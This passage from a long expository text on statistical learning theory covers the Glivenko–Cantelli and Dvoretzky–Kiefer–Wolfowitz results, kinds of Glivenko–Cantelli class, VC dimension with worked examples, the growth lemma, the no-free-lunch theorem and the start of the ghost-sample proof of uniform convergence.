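Both terms come from distribution functions. If we replace the reading of every seed that does not sprout by 2, which is off the scale, the first term is the probability that the altered reading is below t. If we instead replace the reading of every seed that sprouts by −1, the second term is the probability that the altered reading is at least t. Applying the theorem to each altered reading shows that the sample errors of all cut-off rules converge uniformly to their true errors, whatever the distribution of readings and labels.

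On the merchant's ten seeds, the uniform deviation of the cut-off rules and the gap between the two distribution functions are both 0.12. They agree because half of the ten readings lie below the true cut-off of 0.5. They could differ on another sample.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

The 1933 theorem gives no sample size. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the probability of a gap above ε by a constant times exp(−2mε²), without finding the constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2:

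P(sup over t of |F_m(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one hypothesis. For ε = δ = 0.05, the 738 readings that suffice for one threshold fixed in advance therefore suffice for every threshold at once. The grid argument, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, requires 2,145 readings with k = 400 equal steps, which is close to the best choice of k.

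Covering all thresholds costs nothing extra because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for a single one. With 738 readings, the probability that the relative frequency of an event of probability 1/2 is off by more than 0.05 is about 0.7 per cent, not 5. For all thresholds together, 5 per cent is nearly exact. Andrey Kolmogorov showed in 1933 that, for continuous F, the probability of a gap above u/√m tends to

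2 exp(−2u²) − 2 exp(−8u²) + 2 exp(−18u²) − …

For 738 readings and ε = 0.05, u is about 1.36, and the terms after the first add up to less than a millionth. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, derives from Kolmogorov's limit that the constant cannot be less than 2.

Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, avoids the union bound by treating t as if it were time. Let N(t) be the number of readings that are at most t, fix some λ > 0, and define

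M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^N(t) / (1 + λ)^m

As t moves from right to left, each of the N(t) readings that are at most t is also at most a smaller value s with probability F(s)/F(t), independently of the others. So the expected value of M(s), given everything at t and to its right, is M(t). This makes M a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game, and its mean is 1 at every t. By Markov's inequality, M(t) reaches 1/δ at a given t with probability at most δ. Doob's maximal inequality for martingales gives the same bound on the probability that M(t) reaches 1/δ anywhere along its path. A suitable choice of λ then turns the bound on M into a bound on F_m − F.

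Reeve's version is also local, meaning that the margin varies along the line. With 738 readings and a failure probability of 0.05, F_m exceeds F by at most 0.045 anywhere on the line. In the lower tail, where F is at most 0.1, the margin is 0.028.

Statistical model checking estimates a system's behaviour from simulated runs. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality to put a band of half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) around the distribution function of a simulated quantity. With 738 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the half-width is 0.05, so the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the sample, and corresponding ranges hold simultaneously for all other percentiles.

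For the merchant's cut-off rules, the inequality must be applied to both terms of the error. With ε = δ = 0.05, allowing each term a gap of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.025 gives 3,506 seeds. This number is enough for every real cut-off and any amount of randomness in the labels, whereas the bit count gave 5,174 seeds for cut-offs stored in 32 bits. Fewer seeds are enough if the labels follow some unknown cut-off without exception. A rule whose cut-off is too high is then wrong only between the true cut-off and its own. These intervals are nested, so one application of the inequality covers all such rules with the full tolerance of 0.05. A second application covers the rules whose cut-off is too low, and 877 seeds suffice for both.

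### Three kinds of Glivenko–Cantelli class

Rays can be replaced by any class of events or, more generally, of functions. The uniform deviation is then the largest gap between the sample average and the expected value of any function in the class. *Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes* (Dudley, Giné and Zinn, 1991) distinguishes three kinds of class by the role of the distribution D in their definitions.

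| Kind of class | Distributions for which the uniform deviation tends to 0 | Can the sample size needed depend on D? |
|---|---|---|
| Glivenko–Cantelli for D | the one distribution D | yes |
| Universal Glivenko–Cantelli | every distribution | yes |
| Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli | every distribution | no |

Dudley and colleagues call a class uniform Glivenko–Cantelli if for every ε there is a sample size n_0 beyond which, for every D, the uniform deviation exceeds ε with probability at most ε. Here ε is both the accuracy and the failure probability, but applying the definition to the smaller of ε and δ gives the version with separate ε and δ. A hypothesis class therefore has the uniform convergence property exactly when the functions z ↦ ℓ(h, z), one for each hypothesis h, form a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class. Alon and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. Rays are a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli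 class because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound does not depend on D.

### Convergence in probability and with probability one

The 1933 theorem gives convergence with probability one, while the uniform convergence property concerns the probability of a large gap at each sample size, which is convergence in probability. Convergence in probability allows the gap to become large infinitely often in one infinite sequence of draws, provided this happens ever more rarely, whereas convergence with probability one rules this out.

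The weaker statement implies the stronger if the failure probabilities shrink fast enough. When their sum over all sample sizes is finite, a standard lemma implies that, with probability one, only finitely many failures occur. Vapnik and Chervonenkis use this step and give Glivenko's theorem as their example. For rays, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bounds for ε = 0.05 add up to at most 0.05 over all m ≥ 1,798. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the gap is at most 0.05 at 1,798 readings and at every larger number the merchant collects.

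For a single distribution, the two kinds of convergence can differ only if the functions are unbounded. Dudley and colleagues give an example in a space with infinitely many axes. Each draw lands on the i-th axis, on either side of the origin and at distance i/(1 + ln i) from it, with total probability proportional to 1/i². The class consists of the linear functions of norm at most 1, for which the uniform deviation is the length of the average of the draws. The probability that a draw is longer than m shrinks faster than 1/m, and the length of the average tends to 0 in probability. However, the expected length of a draw is infinite, so with probability 1 an infinite sequence of draws contains infinitely many that are at least as long as the number of draws made so far. Each of these moves the average by about 1 or more, so the average does not converge.

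This cannot happen with losses between 0 and 1. Dudley and colleagues quote a theorem of Michel Talagrand (1987) that the two kinds of convergence coincide for a fixed distribution when a single function with a finite expected value bounds the whole class. They also coincide for universal classes, because any such class becomes bounded when a suitable constant is subtracted from each function. For uniform classes, Dudley and colleagues prove that the two kinds coincide under a measurability condition, but did not know whether that condition can be dropped. *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (Caramanis, 2000) still lists the question as open.

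### Classes that separate the kinds

The class of all finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 is not a Glivenko–Cantelli class for the uniform distribution. For any sample, the set of sampled points is finite and so belongs to the class. It has relative frequency 1 and probability 0, so the uniform deviation is always 1. The memorising rules fail for the same reason.

Dudley and colleagues construct a class that is Glivenko–Cantelli under one distribution but not under another. It consists of the measurable subsets of the unit square that each lie within some horizontal line. If the data are uniform on the square, then with probability 1 no two of the m sampled points share a height, so a set in the class contains at most one of them. Its relative frequency is at most 1/m and its probability is 0, so the uniform deviation is 1/m. If the data are instead uniform on one horizontal line,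 the class contains the set of all sampled points, and the uniform deviation is 1.

The class of all subsets of the natural numbers is universal. Fix any distribution on the natural numbers and any ε, and choose M so that the numbers beyond M have total probability below ε/4. For any set A, the gap between frequency and probability is at most the sum of the gaps for the individual numbers 1, …, M, plus the larger of the frequency and the probability of everything beyond M. The sum tends to 0 because it has a fixed number of terms, and the frequency of the tail eventually falls below ε/2. This bound does not depend on A, so it also bounds the uniform deviation.

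The number M depends on the distribution, and no single M works for every distribution. If the k-th number has probability 2^(−k), fewer than 300 draws are enough to reduce the expected uniform deviation to 0.05. If the first million numbers are equally likely, at least 950,000 draws are necessary, as in the earlier example of the merchant's instrument with a million readings. The class is therefore not uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli.

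The same contrast appears for the functions with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. On the interval from 0 to 1 they form a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class, but on the whole real line they form only a universal one. Dudley and colleagues prove this for metric spaces in general, where the uniform property requires that, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space. On the line, such a function can take the values 0 and 1 in any pattern at the whole numbers, so the class is at least as rich as the class of all subsets of the natural numbers.

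Individual points with positive probability never cause a class to fail. Dudley and colleagues conclude that a class is universal if it is Glivenko–Cantelli for every distribution that gives each single point probability 0. They use this to show that part of the class of finite sets is universal. This part consists of the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 that fit into an interval of length 1/n, where n is the number of points in the subset, so it still contains sets of every finite size. When single points have probability 0 and the sample is large, a subset with few points has a small relative frequency, and so does a subset with many points, because it lies in a short interval.

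Without measurability conditions, even a class of nested sets can fail to be Glivenko–Cantelli. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, one can reorder the numbers from 0 to 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let the class contain, for each t, the set of all numbers up to t in the new order. Each set is countable, so it has probability 0 under the uniform distribution, but the set ending at whichever sampled point comes last in the new order contains the whole sample. The quantile proof fails at its first step because F(t) is 0 for every t, which leaves no grid to choose. Caramanis uses this kind of example to show that a finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points on which a class produces every possible labelling) does not by itself make a class universal Glivenko–Cantelli.

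### The 1971 criterion for a fixed distribution

Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a test that decides the question for a given distribution. Let N(x_1, …, x_m) be the number of different labellings of the sample that the class produces, where an event labels a point by whether it contains the point. The uniform deviation tends to 0 in probability if and only if

E[log₂ N(x_1, …, x_m)] / m → 0

Here E is the average over samples from D. The ratio measures, in bits per observation, how many labellings the class can produce on a typical sample. It is at most 1, because m points have only 2^m labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the expected logarithm the entropy of the class.

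Rays produce m + 1 labellings of m distinct points, so the ratio is 0.35 for ten points and 0.01 for a thousand. The finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 produce all 2^m labellings under the uniform distribution, so the ratio stays at 1. For the subsets of the natural numbers, the logarithm of the number of labellings is the number of different values in the sample. When the k-th number has probability 2^(−k), a thousand draws contain about ten different values, and the ratio is again about 0.01. When a million numbers are equally likely, a thousand draws are almost all different, and the ratio is above 0.999. It eventually approaches 0, but is still 0.1 after ten million draws.

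The criterion is sufficient because two events that label the sample identically have the same relative frequency, so the union bound needs only one term per labelling. Each term is exponentially small, and the number of labellings grows more slowly than any exponential, so the sum tends to 0. For the converse, Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that the ratio always has a limit c. If c is positive, some fixed fraction of the sample consists of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the sample is split at random into halves. Some event in the class contains exactly those of the freely labelled points that fell into the first half, and its frequencies in the two halves differ too much for both to be close to its probability. Therefore, for a small enough ε, the probability that the uniform deviation exceeds ε tends to 1.

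If the class consists of the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 0.3, and the data are uniform from 0 to 1, then c is 0.3 and the uniform deviation tends to 0.3. The class fails because it can produce every labelling of the sample points that fall in that interval, which has probability 0.3. By another theorem of Talagrand, every failure has this form, under a measurability condition. A class of events fails for D exactly when there is a region of positive probability, containing no single point of positive probability, such that the class produces every labelling of almost every finite sample from the region.

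Steele (1978), in *Empirical Discrepancies and Subadditive Processes*, gives entropy criteria for convergence with probability one and applies them to classes that include the convex sets. In the plane, the convex sets are a Glivenko–Cantelli class for the uniform distribution on a disc but not for the uniform distribution on its bounding circle, because a polygon with any chosen sample points on the circle as its corners contains none of the others.

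For the uniform property, Dudley and colleagues consider the worst sample instead of the average over samples. Under their measurability condition, a class of events is uniform Glivenko–Cantelli if and only if the logarithm of the largest number of labellings it gives to any m points, divided by m, tends to 0. The class of all subsets of the natural numbers fails this condition, since it labels any m different numbers in all 2^m ways. For bounded real-valued functions, the condition instead uses the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to within ε on the sample points, and it must hold for every ε.

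### What makes a class universal

Dudley and colleagues did not fully characterise the universal Glivenko–Cantelli classes. They had sufficient conditions and necessary conditions, and, assuming the continuum hypothesis, examples showing that some of these did not match. All the universal classes of sets they knew of came from classes of finite VC dimension by a construction that discards small pieces.

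van Handel (2010), in *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property*, closed the gap for bounded classes that a countable subset approximates at every point, on the kinds of space that occur in practice. One of his conditions generalises the quantile grid. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, one nowhere above the other, whose expected values differ by at most ε. It covers every function that lies between them. In the 1933 proof, the rays at neighbouring grid points form a 1/k-bracket, and k of these cover all rays. The same argument works for any class that finitely many ε-brackets cover, for each ε. Van Handel proves that a class is universal if and only if this is possible for every distribution, so in this setting the method of 1933 is always available.

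His combinatorial condition involves no probabilities. For events, it rules out any infinite sequence C_1, C_2, … such that, for each set of indices, some point lies in exactly those C_i and in no others. In the standard example of such a sequence, each point is an infinite record of coin tosses, and C_i is the event that the i-th toss is heads. If the tosses are fair and independent, every C_i has probability 1/2, but after any number m of draws some position shows heads in all of them, because each of the infinitely many positions does so with probability 2^(−m). *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2025) uses this countable class to motivate estimators other than the sample average, since anyone who knows that the coins are fair can answer 1/2 for all of them. By van Handel's theorem, every class in his setting that is not universal contains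 a sequence with the same structure.

Van Handel shows that for universal classes, the averages still converge uniformly when the draws are dependent, as long as they form a stationary sequence, meaning that their joint distribution does not change over time. If the sequence is also ergodic, meaning that a single long run is representative of the whole process, the limit is the true expected value. Daily weather records are not independent, but they can satisfy these conditions.

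*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) often assumes the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property when studying how quickly ERM's error approaches the best error in a class for each distribution separately. This guarantee is weaker than agnostic PAC learnability because no single sample size works for all distributions, but it can describe what happens as data accumulate from one fixed source.

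A proof that covers a class with finitely many brackets can show that the uniform deviation vanishes for each distribution, but in general it cannot give one sample size for all of them. Van Handel constructs a countable class of subsets of the natural numbers that has VC dimension 2 and is therefore uniform Glivenko–Cantelli. Yet for any rate of growth as ε shrinks, some distribution requires more brackets for this class than that rate allows.

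## Deciding whether an infinite class has the property: the VC dimension

The uniform convergence property requires one sample size that works for all distributions, so a test for it should depend only on the class. The number of hypotheses depends only on the class, but knowing that this number is infinite doesn't determine whether the class has the property. The merchant's cut-off rules form an infinite class that has it, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, while the infinite class of all rules on the interval from 0 to 1 does not. The two classes differ in how many ways they can label a finite set of readings.

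### Counting labellings

The merchant's ten readings divide the possible cut-offs into eleven groups. All cut-offs in a group give the same ten predictions, so the infinite class produces only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis define the growth function of a class as

τ_H(m) = the largest number of different labellings that H produces on any m points

The definition takes the maximum over all choices of m points, so it doesn't depend on any distribution. For cut-off rules, τ_H(m) = m + 1, and for the class of all rules, τ_H(m) = 2^m.

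The uniform deviation concerns the hypotheses' errors. Given the true labels of a sample, each labelling by a hypothesis corresponds to exactly one pattern of right and wrong predictions, so there are as many error patterns as labellings.

Two rules that agree on the sample can still have different true errors, so one cannot simply put τ_H(m) in place of |H| in the union bound. The repair uses a second, imaginary sample. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, shows that the largest excess of true error over sample error in the class has an expected value of at most

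√(2 ln τ_H(m) / m)

For cut-off rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.043. If the class produces all 2^m labellings, it is √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, for every m, which is useless because no gap exceeds 1. The bound shrinks to zero only if the logarithm of the growth function grows more slowly than m.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

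A class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it, so a class that shatters no set of d + 1 points shatters no larger set either. To prove that the VC dimension is d, one therefore

1. exhibits one set of d points and a hypothesis for each of its 2^d labellings, and
2. shows that for every set of d + 1 points some labelling is missing.

One well-chosen set is enough to prove a lower bound on the VC dimension. Sutherland gives the example of discs in the plane, which have VC dimension 3. Discs can pick out any subset of the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the dimension is at least 3, even though they cannot pick out the two outer points of three on a line without the middle one.

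A class needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter d points, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|H|. It can be much smaller. For the merchant's thousand cut-offs, log₂|H| is almost 10, but the VC dimension is 1.

### Five classes worked through

Cut-off rules have VC dimension 1. A cut-off of 0.4 labels the reading 0.5 as 1, and a cut-off of 0.6 labels it as 0, so a single reading can receive either label. Two readings a < b cannot receive all four combinations of labels, because no cut-off rule labels a as 1 and b as 0.

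**Intervals have VC dimension 2.** Suppose seeds fail when they are too dry or too wet, and the merchant predicts sprouting for readings between two limits. An interval can contain both of the readings 0.3 and 0.6, either one alone, or neither. But no interval contains the outer two of three readings without the middle one. *Understanding Machine Learning* extends the argument to rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest of five points also contains the rest, so the VC dimension is at most 4. It is exactly 4 because rectangles can pick out every subset of four points arranged in a diamond.

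The class of half-spaces in n dimensions has VC dimension n + 1. Each rule predicts 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0, where w is a vector of n weights and b is an offset. These rules shatter the n + 1 points consisting of the origin and the unit vectors e_1, …, e_n. If the desired labels are y_0 for the origin and y_i for e_i, written as +1 or −1, setting w_i = y_i and b = y_0/2 produces them. Then w·x + b equals y_0/2 at the origin, which has the sign of y_0, and y_i + y_0/2 at e_i, which has the sign of y_i.

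For the upper bound, Kakade, in *Growth Functions and the VC dimension*, uses Radon's lemma, by which any n + 2 points in n dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. (The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points.) To prove the lemma, attach a final coordinate 1 to each point. The result is n + 2 vectors in n + 1 dimensions, which must be linearly dependent, so there are numbers α_i, not all zero, with

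Σ α_i x_i = 0 and Σ α_i = 0

The points with positive α_i form one group, and the others form the second. If A is the sum of the positive α_i, the shared point is both the average of the first group with weights α_i/A and the average of the second with weights −α_i/A. No half-space can contain the whole first group and none of the second, because the shared point would then lie both inside and outside it. For four points in the plane, either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

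Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension because they shatter any m points on a circle, by the same polygon construction that shows uniform convergence fails for the uniform distribution on the circle. On a straight line, convex sets reduce to intervals and shatter at most two points (Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich, 2026, *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*).

**Sine waves: infinite.** The rule predicts + where sin(ωx) is positive and − elsewhere, so it has a single parameter, the frequency ω. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives an explicit frequency for any labelling y_1, …, y_m of the points x_i = 2π·10^(−i):

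ω = ½ (1 + the sum of 10^i over all i with y_i = −)

The angle ωx_j is π times the sum of 10^(−j) and the terms 10^(i−j) for the points labelled −. Terms with i > j are even numbers, so they add whole turns and do not affect the sine. If point j is labelled −, its term adds exactly π, half a turn. The terms with i < j add up to less than 1/9, and 10^(−j) is at most 1/10, so the remaining angle is positive and below 0.22π. The sine is therefore positive at points labelled + and negative at points labelled −. For three points labelled +, −, +, the formula gives ω = 50.5. The angles are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive.

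### Why counting parameters misleads

Cut-offs have one parameter, intervals two, and half-spaces in n dimensions n + 1, and in each case the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. The two numbers can differ, however. The sine rules have one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Writing the merchant's cut-off as the sum of three numbers gives the rule three parameters, but the class is unchanged and its VC dimension is still one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise observes that trivial redescriptions change a parameter count, and concludes that capacity in the VC sense need not match traditional notions of simplicity.

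The sine rules need more digits in ω to shatter more points. If a computer stores ω in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 members and shatters at most 32 points, so the infinite VC dimension applies to the idealised class, where ω can be any real number.

The VC dimension also doesn't measure how simple a single rule is. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, writes the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplies every hypothesis in a class by the same fixed function f. The VC dimension stays the same however irregular f is, because the multiplication only permutes the labellings of each set of points.

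### The growth lemma

Up to the VC dimension d, the growth function equals 2^m. Beyond d it must be smaller than 2^m, and one might expect it to fall only slightly short, or to grow at some intermediate rate such as 2^√m. Neither can happen. Either τ_H(m) = 2^m for every m, or the VC dimension is a finite number d and, for every m,

τ_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 the sum is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m of degree d.

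Sutherland derives this from a lemma of Alain Pajor, which says that the number of labellings a class produces on a finite set S is at most the number of subsets of S it shatters, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on the number of labellings. If the class H produces only one labelling of S, the bound holds because H shatters the empty set. Otherwise some point x in S receives both labels, and we can split H into the rules that label x as 1 and the rules that label x as 0. The two halves have no labelling of S in common, so the number of labellings H produces is the sum of the numbers for the halves. Each half produces fewer labellings than H, so by induction it shatters at least as many subsets of S as it produces labellings.

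It remains to check that H shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves do in total. H shatters every subset that either half shatters, but the total counts a subset T twice if both halves shatter it. Such a T cannot contain x, because all the rules in one half agree on x. H also shatters T with x added, since one half gives every labelling of T with x labelled 1 and the other gives every labelling of T with x labelled 0. Neither half shatters this larger set, and different sets T give different larger sets, so the larger sets make up for the double counting. This proves Pajor's lemma.

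If the VC dimension is d, every subset that H shatters has at most d points, and the sum above counts all subsets of at most that size. Multiplying the i-th term by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, and extending the sum to i = m does not decrease it. By the binomial theorem, the new sum equals (m/d)^d (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m.

Intervals on three readings illustrate the lemma. They produce seven labellings, all except the one that picks out only the outer two readings. They also shatter seven subsets, namely the empty set, the three single readings and the three pairs. The table compares the growth function with the lemma's bound for ten points.

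| Class | Parameters | VC dimension | Most labellings of ten points | Bound from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off rules | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | 56 | 56 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 3 | 92 | 176 |
| Convex sets in the plane | no finite number | infinite | 1,024 | none |
| Sine waves | 1 | infinite | 1,024 | none |

The figure of 92 comes from a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis use for half-spaces. Each sample point x defines a plane w·x + b = 0 in the three-dimensional space of the parameters (w, b), and all parameters in the same region between the planes give the sample the same labels. Ten planes through the origin divide the space into at most 92 regions.

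On 1,000 points, a class of VC dimension 3 produces at most 166,667,501 of the roughly 10^301 possible labellings. The natural logarithm of this bound is 18.9, and doubling the number of points to 2,000 adds only 2.1. In general, ln τ_H(m)/m tends to 0 if the VC dimension is finite and equals ln 2 for every m if it is infinite. For classes of events, the worst-sample criterion of Dudley, Giné and Zinn for uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes therefore holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

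Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove the lemma in a slightly weaker form. Their bound is m^n + 1, where n is the smallest size at which the class shatters no set, or d + 1 in current terms. For cut-off rules on ten points, this gives 101 instead of 11. Their proof, like the one by Blum and Sharma (2025) in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, removes one point at a time. Some labellings of the remaining m − 1 points extend to the removed point in only one way, and others extend in both ways. The latter form a class of VC dimension at most d − 1, so the induction adds a bound for (m − 1, d) to one for (m − 1, d − 1), and Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients combines them.

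Others proved the lemma independently for different reasons. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, Norbert Sauer was answering a problem of Paul Erdős, while Saharon Shelah, with Micha Perles, needed it for a theory of stable models in logic. The book also recounts Gil Kalai's story that Perles later forgot having proved the lemma and proved it again when Benjy Weiss asked him about a similar result in ergodic theory.

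### Infinite VC dimension rules the property out

Suppose H has infinite VC dimension. Then for any sample size m, H shatters some set C of 2m points. Let D be the distribution that draws points uniformly from C and labels them by some target rule h* in H. A sample of m draws contains at most m different points of C. Because H shatters C, some h in H agrees with h* on every sampled point and disagrees with h* on every other point of C. The sample error of h is 0, but its true error is the share of C outside the sample, which is at least 1/2.

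The uniform deviation is therefore at least 1/2 on every sample of size m. Since m was arbitrary, no sample size achieves an accuracy ε below 1/2, so H does not have the uniform convergence property. If C has km points instead of 2m, the deviation is at least 1 − 1/k, so taking k large enough rules out any ε below 1. The merchant's instrument with k equally likely readings was an example of this construction.

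The same argument gives a minimum sample size when the VC dimension is a finite number d. On d shattered points, m draws leave a gap of at least 1 − m/d, so reaching accuracy ε takes at least (1 − ε)d examples. Half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions have VC dimension 1,001, so they need at least 951 examples for ε = 0.05.

The distribution in the argument changes with m, so uniform convergence can still hold under every fixed distribution for a class of infinite VC dimension. The class of all subsets of the natural numbers is an example.

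### No free lunch

The hypothesis h in this argument makes no mistakes on the sample, so ERM may return it and fail. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every other learning algorithm can fail too. For every learning algorithm and every m up to half the VC dimension, there is a distribution D such that some hypothesis in H has a true error of 0, yet with probability at least 1/7 the algorithm, given m examples, returns a rule with a true error above 1/8.

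Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points. Let D be the uniform distribution on these points, and label each point by an independent toss of a fair coin. Whatever the tosses, some hypothesis in H matches all the labels and so has zero error. A sample of m draws misses at least half of the points. The labels of the missed points are independent of everything the algorithm has received, so its prediction on each of them is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over the tosses and the samples, its true error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one fixed labelling must give an expected true error no smaller than this average. If p is the probability that the error exceeds 1/8 under that labelling, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p is at least 1/7.

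A class of infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable, even when some hypothesis in it has zero error. Holzman and colleagues note that the argument applies to any method of estimating errors, not just the sample average. By the three-line lemma, accurate estimates of any kind would give a successful learner.

The theorem is about the worst case. Sutherland mentions a claim on a website that the result "calls the whole of science into question", and replies that the world is not uniformly random and that some kinds of hypothesis work better than others in practice.

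### The fundamental theorem

For rules that predict one of two labels, with the usual loss of 0 or 1, the following statements about a class H are equivalent:

- H has the uniform convergence property.
- Every ERM rule is a successful agnostic PAC learner for H.
- H is agnostically PAC learnable.
- Every ERM rule is a successful PAC learner for H in the realisable case, where some hypothesis in H makes no errors.
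- H is PAC learnable in the realisable case.
- The VC dimension of H is finite.

*Understanding Machine Learning* calls this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning and credits the link between VC dimension and PAC learnability to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989). The proof is a cycle of implications, most of which are easy to show.

| Step | Argument |
|---|---|
| Uniform convergence implies that ERM succeeds | The three-line lemma for ε/2-representative samples |
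| If ERM succeeds, the class is learnable | ERM is itself a learning algorithm |
| Success on all distributions implies success in the realisable case | The realisable distributions are among them |
| Learnability in the realisable case implies finite VC dimension | The no-free-lunch theorem |
| Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence | The growth lemma, with a second, imaginary sample |

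A guarantee that some hypothesis is perfect therefore makes no additional classes learnable, although it reduces the number of examples needed. It also follows that plain ERM can learn any class of two-label rules that some algorithm can learn, but this can fail for other kinds of label or loss.

The step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence needs a measurability condition. The example of nested countable sets shows this only under the continuum hypothesis. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) proves it from the standard axioms of set theory alone. The class in the proof consists of the empty set, the whole interval from 0 to 1, and another chain of nested sets. Under a suitable distribution, each set in the chain has probability 0, but every measurable set that contains their union has probability 1. Nested sets cannot shatter two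 points, so the VC dimension is 1.

Suppose every point has the label 1. The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the sampled points, or the whole interval if no set does. It makes no mistakes on the sample. But whenever all the sampled points lie in the union of the chain, it returns a set of probability 0, so its true error is 1. For every m, any event that contains all such samples has probability 1. Campos and colleagues do not rule out that another algorithm learns the same class.

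Such classes do not arise from ordinary formulas. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, considers classes, such as cut-offs, half-spaces and neural networks of a fixed shape, whose hypotheses all come from one measurable formula with real parameters. The standard proof bounds the probability of a certain event, and Gupta proves that in the realisable case this event is always measurable enough to have a probability. Gupta has checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean 4.

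## Proving the uniform law for a class of finite VC dimension

By the growth lemma, a class of finite VC dimension labels a sample in only polynomially many ways, but hypotheses that label the whole sample alike can still have different true errors. The cut-offs 0.47 and 0.55 make the same predictions on the merchant's ten seeds, but their true errors are 0.03 and 0.05. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore eliminate the true error before they count any labellings. For every distribution and every sample of m independent draws, they prove

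P(uniform deviation > ε) ≤ 4 τ_H(2m) exp(−ε²m/8)

The growth function appears at 2m, not m, because the proof uses two samples.

*Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) dates the idea behind the proof to the summer of 1966. Suppose a learner fits a linear separator to l + 1 points and then removes the last one. The separator changes only if that point was one of those that determine it, and there are at most n of these, where n is the dimension of the space. Since the last point is no more likely than any other to be among them, a separator fitted to l points errs on the next point with probability at most n/(l + 1). A test on one extra point thus takes the place of the unknown distribution. Chervonenkis then made the test as long as the training sample and arrived at the growth function the same day. According to Bottou, the 1968 announcement already contains a detailed sketch of the proof.

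### A ghost sample in place of the true error

Let S′ be a second sample of m independent draws from D. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls it a ghost sample and stresses that nobody needs to have it, since the proof only asks what would happen if it existed. Say that S and S′ disagree if some hypothesis in H has sample errors on them that differ by at least ε/2. Then, for m ≥ 2/ε²,

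P(uniform deviation of S > ε) ≤ 2 P(S and S′ disagree)

To prove this, take any S whose uniform deviation exceeds ε and choose a hypothesis h_0 whose gap on S exceeds ε. The choice depends on S but not on S′, so S′ serves as a held-out test set for h_0, and the law for a single hypothesis applies. The variance of L_S′(h_0) is at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, L_S′(h_0) is more than ε/2 away from the true error L_D(h_0) with probability at most 1/(mε²), which is at most 1/2 when m ≥ 2/ε². So for every such S, L_S′(h_0) is within ε/2 of L_D(h_0) with probability at least 1/2 over the draw of S′. When this happens, L_S(h_0) and L_S′(h_0) differ by more than ε/2, because L_S(h_0) is more than ε away from L_D(h_0).

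The final inequality holds even without the condition on m. For any smaller m, exp(−ε²m/8) is above 0.77, so the right-hand side exceeds 3 and the inequality is trivial.

### Dealing the double sample at random

The 2m draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so reordering them changes no probabilities. Drawing S and then S′ is therefore equivalent to drawing 2m points at once and splitting them at random into two halves of m. From then on, as Chervonenkis puts it, "one can forget about the general population", because the 2m points stay fixed and only the split is random.

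Once the 2m points are fixed, only finitely many hypotheses matter, even if the class is infinite. Two hypotheses that agree on all 2m points make the same mistakes in each half, however the points are dealt, so we can keep one hypothesis for each labelling, or at most τ_H(2m) in total. These representatives depend on the 2m points but not on the deal, so the union bound applies. The probability that some hypothesis has error rates on the two halves that differ by more than the allowed amount is then at most τ_H(2m) times the largest such probability for a single labelling. For the merchant's ten seeds and ten ghost seeds, the cut-off rules produce only 21 labellings.

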